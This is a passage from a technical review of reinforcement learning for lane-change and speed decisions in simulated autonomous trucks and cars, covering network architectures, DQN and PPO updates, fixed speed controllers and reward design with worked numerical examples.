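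Huegle and colleagues compared four kinds of input on a circular three-lane motorway in SUMO, with a score that rewarded driving close to the desired speed. With 30 vehicles on the road, Deep Sets scored 215.5, a grid resembling an overhead image 203.2, fixed slots 201.6 and Set2Set 165.0. Set2Set is a recurrent network that repeatedly computes a weighted average over all the cars. When the training data contained only scenes with up to six nearby cars, Deep Sets still scored 213.9, while fixed slots fell to 187.3. Deep Sets' advantage shrank in dense traffic, where there is little room to manoeuvre. A safety module blocked unsafe lane changes throughout, so these scores show how well the agents kept up their speed but provide little information about collisions.

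### Attention and graph networks

Pooling treats all cars alike, but a driver about to turn left cares more about an oncoming car than about one that has already passed. Attention lets the network weight cars according to the situation. In Leurent and Mercat's version, the network computes a query from the ego vehicle's state, and a key and a value from every vehicle's state. The match between query and key determines how much of each value enters the result:

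$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\Big)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the query, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key. The softmax function turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. For example, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three cars give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Reordering the cars moves each key together with its value, so the weighted sum stays the same.

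Leurent and Mercat tested attention at a simulated four-way intersection with up to 15 vehicles, where the agent could only speed up, slow down or hold its speed. They gave three networks about the same number of weights and trained each 120 times. The network that received a plain list of cars learned to accelerate and crashed often. The grid-based network learned to brake, but waited until the intersection was completely clear. The attention network slowed down and used gaps in the traffic. Because the networks were similar in size, this is better evidence for the value of the architecture than the truck comparison, although the task involved no lane changes.

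In *Learning High-Level Decision Making with an Interaction-Aware Attention-Based Network*, Contreras, Poh and colleagues (2026) criticize Deep Sets for combining all cars into a single vector, which obscures how the cars interact. Their network, DecisionPerceiver, replaces the single query from the ego vehicle with a small, fixed set of learned queries (four in the basic version). They trained it with PPO in highway-env and compared it with Leurent and Mercat's attention and two forms of Deep Sets. The table gives the share of 500 test episodes that ended early, which they treat as a measure of collisions.

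| Network | Motorway | Intersection | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | 8.8% | 32.6% | 5.4% |
| Deep Sets with Fourier features | 18.0% | 33.2% | 5.2% |
| Leurent and Mercat's attention | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| DecisionPerceiver | 0% | 43.2% | 0% |

On the motorway, both attention networks eliminated early endings, so the older, simpler one was sufficient. At the intersection, DecisionPerceiver drove fastest, at 8.2 m/s against 6.9 m/s for the older attention network, but it also had the most early endings. A network that represents interactions well can still learn to take risks if the reward favours speed.

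Graph networks can also represent interactions, with vehicles as nodes and their influence on one another as connections. Contreras and colleagues note that these networks become hard to train with many vehicles, and that attention has outperformed them in some driving tasks.

### Learning Q-values

A DQN estimates a Q-value for each action. The true values, which assume that the agent acts as well as possible from then on, satisfy the Bellman equation:

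$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\big]$$

The value of an action is the immediate reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the best action $a'$ in the next state $s'$. The agent does not know the true values, so it calculates this sum using its own estimate of the next action's value and treats the result as a target. Training then moves the estimate for the current action a little towards that target.

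DQN keeps two networks. The online network learns at every step, and the target network is an older copy that supplies the values used to compute the target. If one network supplied both the prediction and the target, every adjustment to it would also shift the target. Hoel and colleagues updated the copy every 30,000 steps.

Suppose the truck covers 22.5 metres in one second, nine tenths of the maximum, and earns a reward of 0.9. The discount factor is 0.99, and the two networks give these estimates for the next state:

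| Next action | Online network | Target network |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 42 | 44 |
| Change left | 45 | 43 |
| Change right | 40 | 41 |

DQN takes the highest value in the target network's column, 44, so the target is 0.9 + 0.99 × 44 = 44.46. Double DQN uses the online network to choose the action and the target network to value it. The online network's highest value is 45, for "change left", and the target network values that action at 43, so the target is 0.9 + 0.99 × 43 = 43.47.

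If the current estimate for the action just taken is 43, the error is 1.46 with DQN and 0.47 with Double DQN. Hoel and colleagues, who used Double DQN, limited every error to between −1 and 1 so that one surprising experience could not change the network too much. After a crash there is no next state, so the target is the penalty of −10.

The correction matters because the highest of several uncertain estimates is usually too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) works through a case in which all $m$ actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average, which is 0.5 for three actions and 0.82 for ten.

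In practice, the overestimation differs between situations and spreads from one estimate to the next through the targets, which can make a poor action look best. If it were equal for every action, the ranking would not change. In some of the Atari games that van Hasselt and colleagues tested, DQN's scores dropped when the overestimation began, and Double DQN learned much more stably.

Double DQN removes only part of the overestimation bias, as *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) points out. Its target network is a past copy of the online network, so the two tend to share errors. The correction did not reduce collisions in Yildirim and colleagues' motorway tests, where, without the lane-change predictions, Double DQN averaged 13.1 collisions and plain DQN averaged 12.7. The agent had only three actions to choose from, so there was less overestimation to correct than there would be with more actions.

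### Replay memory, random actions and the end of the drive

After each second of driving, the truck agent stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay memory with room for 500,000 entries, or about 139 hours of driving. At each training step, it draws 32 entries at random and learns from them. Random draws keep the network from adjusting to one stretch of road at a time, since consecutive seconds on a motorway are nearly identical. They also let it learn from a rare event, such as a collision, more than once.

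The agent has to try some actions that look inferior to learn what they do. Hoel and colleagues lowered the probability of a random action steadily from 1 to 0.1 over the first 500,000 steps and kept it there for the rest of the 2 million, which amount to 23 days of simulated driving. They began updating the network only after 50,000 steps. Random exploration is crude because the agent is as likely to try changing into an occupied lane as into a gap. Yildirim and colleagues also tested a network that explores by adding noise to its own weights. It reached the top score soonest in training and, without the lane-change predictions, had the fewest collisions of their five variants, 11.6 per test.

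Hoel and colleagues kept the last step of each successful drive out of the replay memory because none of the 27 numbers in the state vector measures how far the truck has driven. Each episode covers 800 metres, which takes 32 seconds at top speed, and then the rewards stop. If the last steps were in the memory, the same open road would have a target value of about 44 in the middle of an episode and about 1 at the end, and the network would learn a value between the two.

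### How PPO differs

PPO works with action probabilities instead of Q-values. One part of the network, the actor, outputs them, for example 0.6 for staying in lane, 0.3 for changing left and 0.1 for changing right. Another part, the critic, estimates the value $V$ of the situation as a whole. After each step, the algorithm computes the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. In its simplest form this is

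$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the critic's value estimate is 43 for the current scene and 44 for the next, and the reward is 0.9, the advantage is 1.46 and the action should become more likely.

The difficulty is how much more likely. Ye and colleagues explain that repeated updates on the same data often change the policy so far that they ruin it. A worse policy then leads the agent into different situations, which become its next training data. PPO limits the change with a clipped objective:

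$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the action's new probability with its old one, and $\epsilon$ is usually 0.2. Suppose "change left" had a probability of 0.30 and a positive advantage. The objective rises until the probability reaches 0.36 and then stays flat, so raising the probability further in that update gains nothing. With a negative advantage, the objective rises as the probability falls, but only until it reaches 0.24.

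Clipping removes the incentive for larger changes to the policy but does not forbid them, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms makes the objective a pessimistic estimate. If an update has made a bad action more likely, the full penalty still applies and pushes the probability back down.

DQN can learn from old data, including data from another driver. Huegle and colleagues trained their Q-learning agents entirely on recorded drives with random lane changes. PPO needs fresh data from its current policy for each round of updates. It explores by sampling from its action probabilities, so it needs no separate schedule of random actions, but it stops exploring if one probability approaches 1. In early experiments by Contreras and colleagues, the policy settled on a single action, so they lowered the discount factor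 to 0.95 to prevent this.

Neither method is clearly better for driving. Huegle and colleagues tried PPO first and switched to Q-learning because PPO needed more training. But Pathare and colleagues found that DQN earned the lowest rewards of three algorithms in both of their designs, and that PPO was the most consistent. They used a software library's default settings for all three, so DQN might have done better with tuning.

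### How driving develops during training

Hoel and colleagues tested their agents on 1,000 new episodes after every 50,000 training steps. By the first test, at 100,000 steps, the agent that only chose lanes had learned to stay in its lane almost all the time. It never crashed because a fixed controller set its speed, but slower cars often held it up. By about 600,000 steps it changed lanes when necessary, and at the end of training lane changes made up about 1 per cent of its decisions.

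The agent that also controlled its speed had the opposite fault at first, accelerating most of the time and running into the cars ahead. It then learned to brake, coast and overtake. After 250,000 steps it matched the rule-based reference driver, and after 400,000 it completed every test episode without a collision. Its speed kept improving after that.

The timing of the rewards explains both patterns. Accelerating brings a reward within a second and a lane change brings an immediate penalty, but the benefit of overtaking comes many seconds later. Each Q-learning update passes value back by only one step, so the agent learns about distant benefits last.

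Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern with PPO. The collision rate peaked early in training and then fell from 20 to 2 per cent. A safety module replaced the most dangerous actions during training, so the improvement was not due to the network alone.

Some agents never get past the early stages. In *LA-RL*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared several standard agents in highway-env on 60-second drives. In light traffic, a PPO agent with attention completed 94 per cent of its drives and would look like a good driver if judged by collisions alone, but it had learned to follow the car ahead and changed lane only about once in 17 drives. A DQN agent with a convolutional network averaged 26 m/s and completed 4 per cent of its drives.

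### Language models as part of the network

LA-RL replaces most of the usual network with a small language model of 135 million parameters. A program describes the scene to the model in text, listing the task, the available actions, and the position and speed of each vehicle. Two small networks then take the model's internal representation of this text as input, rather than a written answer. One outputs the probabilities of changing left, staying or changing right, and the other estimates the value of the scene. PPO trains these two networks and the language model's last layer, while the other layers keep their weights from earlier training on ordinary text. LA-RL takes about 0.03 seconds per decision, compared with more than 12 seconds for DiLu, in which a language model reasons about each decision.

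Shu and colleagues trained LA-RL for only 40,000 steps. In 100 drives at each traffic level, it completed 100 per cent in light traffic, 98 per cent in medium traffic and 84 per cent in heavy traffic. A standard PPO agent completed 60, 12 and 5 per cent. LA-RL also changed lane three or four times per drive, so it did not succeed merely by following the car ahead.

The language model may not account for most of LA-RL's success, because the system also uses a new reward and a planner that computes acceleration and steering under distance constraints. Restoring highway-env's own reward lowered success from 97.5 to 92.5 per cent in a four-lane test, and relaxing the planner's constraints lowered it to 90 per cent. Shu and colleagues did not test the same planner and reward with an ordinary network, a comparison that would have measured the language model's contribution. The language model also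 reads the cars as a sequence of text, so their order can again affect the decision, which much smaller networks can guarantee will not happen.

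## Whether the agent or a fixed controller should set the speed

The designer of a lane-change agent can let the agent choose its speed or leave speed to a car-following formula such as IDM. Two experiments on simulated trucks, both from Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo, seem to conflict on which is better. In 2018, Hoel and colleagues found that an agent that controlled both lane and speed drove faster than one that chose only lanes, and just as safely. In 2024, Pathare and colleagues found that an agent that controlled both crashed or left the road in almost a third of its drives, and that letting IDM control the speed nearly eliminated these failures.

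### Lane-only and joint control in the 2018 experiment

Hoel and colleagues trained four versions of their agent. Two chose only lanes and two chose lanes and speed, and in each pair one had the order-independent network and the other a plain, fully connected one. They trained each version five times with different random seeds and tested it on 1,000 new episodes of 800 metres. To measure efficiency, they compared each drive with the same episode driven by IDM and MOBIL:

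$$\tilde{p} = \frac{d}{d_{\text{max}}} \cdot \frac{\bar{v}}{\bar{v}_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance the truck covered, $d_{\text{max}}$ is 800 metres, and $\bar{v}$ and $\bar{v}_{\text{ref}}$ are the average speeds of the agent and the reference driver. A completed drive at 10 per cent above the reference speed scores 1.10. A drive at the reference speed that ends in a crash after 400 metres scores 0.5.

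| Agent chooses | Network | Collision-free episodes | Performance index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane only | Order-independent | 100% | 1.01 |
| Lane and speed | Order-independent | 100% | 1.10 |
| Lane only | Plain | 98% | 0.98 |
| Lane and speed | Plain | 86% | 0.96 |

With the order-independent network, the agent that also controlled its speed performed clearly better than the lane-only agent and had no crashes. The lane-only agent and the reference driver both left the speed to IDM, so the lane-only agent's score of 1.01 means it chose lanes about as well as MOBIL. Hoel and colleagues concluded that lane and speed decisions should not be completely separated.

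The joint agent also scored higher than the lane-only agent in a second task, in which the truck had to overtake a slow vehicle on a two-way road with oncoming traffic. Neither agent crashed, and the joint agent scored 1.11 and the lane-only agent 1.06 relative to a truck that never overtook.

With the plain network, letting the agent set the speed raised the share of drives that ended in a crash from 2 to 14 per cent. The performance index barely reflects this increase, because a crash lowers the score only for the rest of that drive. An agent that crashes in one drive out of seven can still score 0.96.

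The 10 per cent gain over the reference is modest in absolute terms, saving about three seconds on an 800-metre stretch. It is also an average over very different drives. In most, the agent and the reference driver had similar speeds, and in some the lane ahead was free from the start, so both drove at top speed throughout. In a few, a small difference in behaviour left one of them boxed in behind slow cars. Hoel (2021) reports in *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning* that the joint agent needed about a million training steps, or some 300 hours of simulated driving, to reach its final score.

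### Better strategies or a stronger engine

Hoel and colleagues explain the joint agent's lead by its freedom to find better strategies. But its truck could also accelerate faster, at up to 2 m/s² compared with 0.7 m/s² under IDM. After being held up at 20 m/s, the joint agent can get back to 24 m/s in two seconds on an empty road, while a truck under IDM needs about 17 seconds and covers nearly half the episode's distance in that time.

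Accelerating a 40-tonne truck at 2 m/s² when it is moving at 20 m/s takes 1.6 megawatts, far more than any road truck's engine delivers. IDM's acceleration at the same speed takes about 330 kilowatts, which is realistic.

The joint agent could also drive closer to other vehicles. IDM's target gap behind a car travelling at 20 m/s is at least 34 metres, whereas the joint agent was penalised only when it came within 4.8 metres of another vehicle. It may have saved time by following more closely, and a count of collisions would not reveal this. The experiment did not include a joint agent limited to IDM's acceleration and following distance, which would have shown how much of the gain came from better coordination.

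A later comparison gives clearer evidence that control over speed allows better strategies. *Optimizing Trajectories for Highway Driving with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mirchevska, Werling and Boedecker, 2022) trains an agent that outputs four numbers: a target speed, a target sideways position, and the time allowed to reach each. A conventional planner turns these numbers into a smooth path, which the car follows for one second before the agent chooses again.

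The researchers tested this agent in 80 SUMO scenarios on a three-lane motorway with 10 to 80 other vehicles. Averaged over ten trained copies, it was faster than a lane-only agent, an IDM driver and two other systems at every traffic density, and it caused no collisions.

In another scenario, slower vehicles surrounded the car and the far left lane was free. The agent that controlled both speed and lane first slowed down, which lowered its immediate reward, then moved across behind its neighbour and accelerated. The lane-only agent and the IDM driver stayed boxed in until the end. An agent that chose between gaps in the traffic also escaped, so escaping depended on being able to drop back, which an agent can do without setting the speed directly.

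Mirchevska and colleagues also tried removing the planner. They collected training data from a car that chose throttle and steering at random every 0.2 seconds. The car usually broke a steering or acceleration limit before it had gained much speed, so the data contained few useful examples. An agent trained on this data never learned to complete a drive. An agent that gathers its own experience could have improved its data as it learned, but the failure still shows how much a fixed layer below the agent can simplify the task.

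### Two control loops in the 2024 experiment

Pathare and colleagues gave the fixed controller a larger role. In their baseline design, the agent chooses both a lane and a change of speed once a second. In their new design, the agent sets a time gap or a desired speed, or starts a lane change, and IDM controls the speed. The agent therefore still has some influence over speed, unlike Hoel and colleagues' lane-only agent.

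In the new design, the agent and IDM run at different rates. Each second, the agent reads the traffic scene and picks one action from its list, such as setting a time gap of 2 seconds. IDM uses this choice and the latest desired speed to set the truck's speed in SUMO, then repeats the calculation every 0.1 seconds with fresh values for the gap and the closing speed. After a lane change, the agent's next choice comes four seconds later instead of one.

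The difference matters when the vehicle ahead brakes just after the agent chooses an action. At 25 m/s, a truck whose agent sets the speed travels 25 metres before the next decision, whereas IDM responds within 2.5 metres.

Pathare and colleagues tested both designs on a motorway with 15 cars, which drove at 15 to 35 m/s and changed lanes themselves. Each drive covered 2,200 metres unless it ended early. The figures are for agents trained with PPO and are averages over five validations of 100 drives each.

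| | Agent sets speed and lane | Agent sets targets for IDM |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 70.6% | 97.8% |
| Ran out of time | 0% | 0.6% |
| Collided or left the road | 29.4% | 1.6% |
| Average speed | 19.43 m/s | 18.56 m/s |
| Average distance covered | 1,668 m | 2,178 m |

Using IDM slowed the car slightly. At the average speeds, a full drive takes about 118 seconds with IDM and 113 without. The comparison is imperfect because the baseline's average includes many drives that a crash cut short. Still, the result runs against one of the researchers' hopes. They had criticized agents that change speed step by step for taking too long to reach top speed on an empty road, but their own step-by-step agent was faster than the one using IDM.

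### Why so many crashes disappeared

The drop is too large to be due to chance, since the percentages correspond to 147 failed drives out of 500 for the baseline and 8 out of 500 for the new design. The choice of algorithm doesn't explain it either, because DQN, PPO and advantage actor-critic all earned higher rewards with the new design. Both designs also had the same observations, reward and traffic.

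One possible reason is that the new design leaves the agent fewer ways to go wrong, because a bad choice is less likely to cause a collision. If an untrained agent keeps choosing "maintain speed" behind a slower car, the baseline truck runs into it, while in the new design IDM slows the truck down. The number of actions has little to do with this, since the new design has eight and the baseline's four speed changes and three lane choices make at most twelve combinations.

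The agent has this protection before it has learned anything, which helps explain why Hoel and colleagues' lane-only agent did not crash even in its first test. In *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2020), the agent chooses a desired speed of 0, 3 or 5 m/s and IDM calculates the acceleration. The paper gives the same reason for this design, that the agent does not need to learn to brake for a car in front, and compares the design to a shield against unsafe actions.

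IDM protects the truck only from the vehicle ahead. The agent can still cut in front of a faster car or steer off the road. Pathare and colleagues report collisions and road departures as a single figure, so readers cannot tell how many of the 147 failures were rear-end collisions that a distance-keeping controller could have prevented. When the researchers replaced the reward with one based on operating costs, some agents with the same IDM controller still failed in 6 to 13 per cent of their drives.

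IDM also has the advantage of acting ten times as often as the agent. The experiment didn't include an agent that sets its own speed every 0.1 seconds, so its results don't separate the effect of acting more often from the effect of IDM's built-in caution. An agent acting that often might well do worse, since Liu and colleagues' agent hardly learned to change lanes when it made a new choice at every step.

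The learning settings are harder to rule out. Pathare and colleagues used the same default settings for both designs, but that does not necessarily make the comparison fair, because settings that suffice for choosing a time gap may be poor for the harder task of controlling speed. Hoel and colleagues had chosen theirs by an informal search around values that worked in earlier research. The 29.4 per cent figure therefore describes an untuned agent, and tuning might have lowered it considerably.

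More training might also have helped, but probably not enough on its own. Pathare and colleagues trained for a million steps. Hoel and colleagues' joint agent stopped crashing in fewer than half as many steps with the order-independent network, although in easier traffic. With the plain network, much longer training did not help. If an agent still crashes after a million steps, changing its network may help more than training it for longer.

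### How the two results fit together

The network architecture is the most likely link between the two experiments. Pathare and colleagues do not describe any order-independent layers, and their library's standard network for a list of numbers is fully connected. Their baseline agent therefore probably resembled the version that crashed in 14 per cent of Hoel and colleagues' tests.

The failure rates in the two experiments are closer than they look because the drives differed in length. If the risk per metre is constant, failing in 29.4 per cent of drives over 2,200 metres corresponds to failing in about 12 per cent over 800 metres. Drive length cannot explain the difference between the two designs within either experiment, since both designs drove the same distance.

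The match in failure rates may be partly a coincidence. In the 2018 traffic, the other cars stayed in their lanes, and Hoel and colleagues deleted episodes whose starting positions made a collision unavoidable. In the 2024 traffic, cars could change lanes in front of the truck, which should make the later task harder for any agent.

Even with these reservations, the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, agents with a plain network crashed more often when they also controlled speed. Only Hoel and colleagues tested joint control with a network suited to the input, and there the extra crashes disappeared. A fixed speed controller therefore helps most when the learner is weak, and a good learner can be given more freedom. This could be tested by giving Pathare and colleagues' baseline agent an order-independent network. If its failures fell to a few per cent, safety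 would be a much weaker reason to use IDM.

### Later systems and the remaining disagreement

None of the later studies repeats either comparison exactly, but several are relevant. Hoel has used both approaches. In *Combining Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning in Tactical Decision Making* (Hoel, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2019), the agent adjusts IDM's desired speed and time gap, and a rule removes actions that lead to a collision. Hoel reports that this agent needed 100,000 training samples, compared with 2 million for the 2018 agents. However, it also used a model of the traffic to search through possible futures before each decision, so the reduction is weak evidence about the effect of using IDM. His 2020 agent set its own acceleration again.

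The broadest support for delegation comes from work outside motorway driving. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares three ways for an agent to control a vehicle in rare and difficult traffic scenes. Agents had a no-collision score of 0.905 out of 1 when they chose high-level actions for the simulator to carry out, 0.507 when they controlled the vehicle directly, and 0.285 when they drew a path for a controller to follow. So adding a controller is not enough. It has to take over the part of the task that the agent does badly, which here included keeping to movements the vehicle could physically make.

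The objection to a fixed controller is that it limits what the agent can learn. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving*, argue that such a controller may respond badly to sudden changes or carry out a different action from the one the agent chose, and that training cannot correct either fault because it never adjusts the controller. They instead train two policies together, one that chooses a manoeuvre for a longer period and one that issues control commands at short intervals. They report better efficiency, consistency and safety than other methods, both in a simulator and on recorded motorway traffic.

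Even this system combines learning with a conservative, pre-written control model. When the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, it moves the learned command towards that model's command. Hoel likewise assumes that a separate safety layer monitors his agents' decisions. The disagreement is therefore mainly about ordinary driving, where a fixed controller may make the car somewhat slower. Both sides want a fixed controller to be able to intervene in an emergency.

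Pathare (2026), in *Efficient Tactical Decision Making for Trucks in Highway Traffic*, argues that speed should be left to a fixed controller because learned policies are too uncertain to control something so critical to safety. The remaining risk then lies in the lane changes. Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, kept the IDM design and added a rule that blocks lane changes into gaps that are too small. Without the rule, fewer of the trained driving styles were free of collisions, even though IDM still controlled the speed.

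Pathare also concedes that letting the agent choose a speed setting or a lane change, but not both at once, is a simplification. She plans to let it choose the two together, as Hoel and colleagues' 2020 agent does.

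## How the reward weighs speed against collisions

A fixed speed controller prevents some crashes, but the agent still decides when to move into a gap in the next lane. How much risk it takes there depends on the reward, because training favours the behaviour that earns the highest total. The designer chooses how large the collision penalty is relative to the reward for driving, which determines how many seconds of driving reward a collision cancels out.

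### The 2018 reward in full

In 2018, Hoel and colleagues gave their truck agents this reward for each one-second step without a crash:

$$r_t = \frac{\Delta d_t}{\Delta d_{\max}} - 10\,N_t - L_t$$

Here $\Delta d_t$ is the distance covered in that second and $\Delta d_{\max}$ is 25 metres, the distance covered at top speed, so the first term is at most 1. $N_t$ is 1 in a near collision, when another vehicle is within 4.8 metres (one car length), and $L_t$ is 1 when the agent orders a lane change. Otherwise, each is 0. If the agent collides or leaves the road, it receives −10 and the episode ends.

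The agent therefore receives a reward of 0.8 for a second at 20 m/s, or −0.2 if it orders a lane change during that second. Overtaking increases the total reward only through the extra distance the agent covers afterwards.

In 2020, Hoel and colleagues kept the penalties for collisions and lane changes but widened the definition of a close call. The agent lost 10 for making another vehicle brake harder than 4.5 m/s², or for driving with a time gap below 2.5 seconds. At 25 m/s that gap is 62.5 metres, up from 4.8 metres in the earlier reward. Pathare and colleagues based their 2024 reward on this one, but left out the braking penalty for simplicity and added a bonus for reaching the target, equal to 100 divided by the travel time. A truck at top speed needs 88 seconds for the 2,200 metres, so the bonus is worth about as much as one extra second of driving.

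Designers have little guidance on choosing reward values. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that ISO 26262 and SOTIF, two vehicle safety standards, do not define safety in a way that a designer could turn into a reward. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications and learned from the researchers behind eight of them how they had chosen their rewards. In all eight cases, the researchers had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably.

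### How large a collision risk is worth taking

With a discount factor of 0.99, driving at top speed for ever is worth

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100$$

A truck that could have had this future loses 110 in a crash, of which the penalty makes up only 10.

Suppose a slow car holds the truck at 70 per cent of its top speed, or 63 km/h. If the truck never gets past, its future is worth 70. A lane change costs 1 and leads either to a crash, with probability $p$, or to endless driving at top speed. Overtaking pays if

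$$100(1-p) - 10p - 1 > 70, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p < \frac{29}{110} \approx 26\%$$

An agent that maximized this reward would accept a crash in one of every four such manoeuvres. If the slow car will be out of the way after 20 seconds, waiting is worth 94.5, and the limit on crash risk for overtaking at once falls to about 4 per cent. If a perfectly safe gap will open in three seconds, the limit is about 0.8 per cent.

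These limits assume that the truck reaches top speed immediately and never meets another slow vehicle, that any crash happens at once, and that the agent knows the risk. The first two assumptions make overtaking look better than it is. The calculation leaves out near-collision penalties, which would lower the limits. If the manoeuvre always brought the truck within 4.8 metres of another vehicle for one second, the 26 per cent limit would fall to 17 per cent, and in the 20-second case overtaking would not increase the total reward even with no risk of a crash.

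The limits do not predict how often an agent will crash. Both 2018 agents completed all their test episodes without a collision when they used the order-independent network, probably because braking or waiting briefly was nearly always better than taking a risky gap. The agents had reason to avoid a crash when a safe alternative reduced their reward only slightly, but the reward would not have stopped them from risking one when the alternative was a long delay.

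Doubling the collision penalty to 20 lowers the 26 per cent limit only to 24 per cent, because most of what the agent loses in a crash is future reward. Reducing the discount factor to 0.9 has a larger effect. Endless driving is then worth 10 instead of 100, so the agent gains less from overtaking and the limit drops to 10 per cent. At the original discount factor, the penalty would have to be about 44,500 to bring the limit in the 20-second case down to one crash in 10,000 manoeuvres.

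Knox and colleagues applied a related test to nine published driving rewards, comparing the undiscounted total for a drive that ends in a crash halfway with the total for a car that stays parked. The crash scored higher under seven of the nine. They then calculated how far a car would have to drive per collision for driving and staying parked to score the same. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American and still score as well as a parked car. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

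The 2018 truck reward was not among the nine, but it can fail the same test. Driving half of the 800 metres at top speed earns 16, and a crash then reduces the total to 6, which is still more than the zero for standing still. One second within 4.8 metres of the other vehicle before the impact would lower the total to −4, so whether the reward fails depends on how the crash happens.

A practical argument for low collision penalties is that high ones can stop an agent from learning. A beginner crashes often, so if the penalty for each crash is very large, the agent may earn more reward by not driving at all. It then stops moving and never gathers the experience it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but object to lowering the penalty in the task definition to suit a beginner. They suggest starting from an already competent policy, or starting with a small collision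 penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

### Loopholes in the reward

The lane-change penalty fixed a flaw in the reward that had let the 2018 truck agent drive between two lanes, where it covered as much distance as within one. However, the penalty also applies to useful lane changes. Knox and colleagues classify such penalties as reward shaping, or rewarding a way of driving instead of its outcome, and warn that they can discourage a driver from moving away from someone who behaves erratically. This effect is small in the truck reward. If the expected future reward is 100, a lane change increases the expected reward only if it lowers the collision risk by more than 0.9 percentage points. An agent facing a risk of 0.5 per cent in its present lane would therefore earn more reward on average by staying there.

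Penalties that build up over time can make crashing the higher-scoring choice. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a car whose route is blocked by a stationary obstacle. If the reward penalises the car for every second without progress, the total eventually exceeds the collision penalty, and driving into the obstacle scores better than waiting. The 2018 truck reward has no penalty for standing still, but its near-collision penalty recurs every second. A truck that would otherwise spend 12 seconds within 4.8 metres of another vehicle would score higher by crashing immediately. On a motorway it could normally brake and drop back, so this is unlikely to arise in practice.

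### A reward in euros

One way to avoid arbitrary weights is to express everything in money. Pathare and colleagues tried this with the truck agent that sets targets for IDM. The reward for each step was

$$r_t = -C_{\text{el}}\,e_t - C_{\text{dr}}\,\Delta t - 0.1\,L_t - 1000\,H_t + 2.78\,W A_t$$

Electricity costs $C_{\text{el}}$ = €0.50 per kilowatt-hour, and the driver costs $C_{\text{dr}}$ = €50 per hour. Each step uses energy $e_t$ and lasts $\Delta t$. $H_t$ is 1 for a collision, a near collision or a departure from the road, $L_t$ is 1 for a lane change, and $A_t$ is 1 on arrival. $W$ is an adjustable weight on the revenue.

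The energy used is distance times force, which is the sum of air drag, rolling resistance and whatever is needed to accelerate 40 tonnes. At a steady 22 m/s the force is about 3,000 newtons, so the 2,200-metre trip takes 1.85 kilowatt-hours and costs €0.93. The driver costs €1.39 for the 100 seconds. Revenue is set 20 per cent above these two costs, at €2.78, which leaves a profit of €0.46 for a perfect trip.

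With these realistic values ($W = 1$), the agent drove at only 2.39 m/s and reached the target in 3.6 per cent of test drives. Most other drives hit the 500-step limit. Multiplying the revenue by 10 did not help, but multiplying it by 36 produced an agent that reached the target in 98.8 per cent of drives and failed in 0.8 per cent.

| Reward | Reached target | Ran out of time | Collided or left the road | Average speed |
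|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue × 1 | 3.6% | 93.4% | 3.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Revenue × 10 | 1.0% | 96.8% | 2.2% | 1.56 m/s |
| Revenue × 36 | 98.8% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 18.24 m/s |
| Actual costs only | 2.5% | 91.3% | 6.2% | 2.14 m/s |
| Actual costs only, in stages | 7.15% | 83.25% | 9.6% | 2.99 m/s |
| Costs divided by distance | 73.25% | 23.25% | 3.5% | 14.42 m/s |
| Costs divided by distance, in stages | 73.5% | 23.6% | 2.9% | 14.18 m/s |

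The slow agent spent €6.88 per drive on energy and wages, nearly all of it on wages, while the fast one spent €3.58. SUMO's own driver model cost €3.85 in the same traffic. Pathare and colleagues attribute the slow agent's failure to the small profit, which gave it too weak a signal to learn from.

Discounting weakens that signal further. At the start of the trip, revenue 100 seconds away is worth only €1.02, while the costs along the way add up to €1.47, so a perfect trip has a value of −€0.45. Standing still until time runs out is worth −€1.38, so driving is better by only 93 cents. If any crash comes halfway through the trip, a collision risk of about 0.15 per cent cancels this advantage, and an agent early in training cannot drive that safely.

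With 36 times the positive reward, the same calculation gives a limit of nearly 6 per cent. The new reward therefore allowed far more risk, yet the resulting agent failed in only 0.8 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for the crawling agent. A strict collision penalty is of little use if the agent never learns to drive under it.

The €1,000 price of a collision was not especially strict either, since it represents only the part of an insurance claim that the truck's owner pays. Knox and colleagues, who proposed money as a common unit for driving rewards, wanted to include the costs to everyone affected. They cite the $11.6 million that the US Department of Transportation used in 2020 as the value of preventing one death. At that value, a collision with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing someone has an expected cost of $1,160, before counting injuries or damage. A reward that included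 such costs would need a much higher collision penalty, which would make the learning problem harder.

### Dividing by distance and learning in stages

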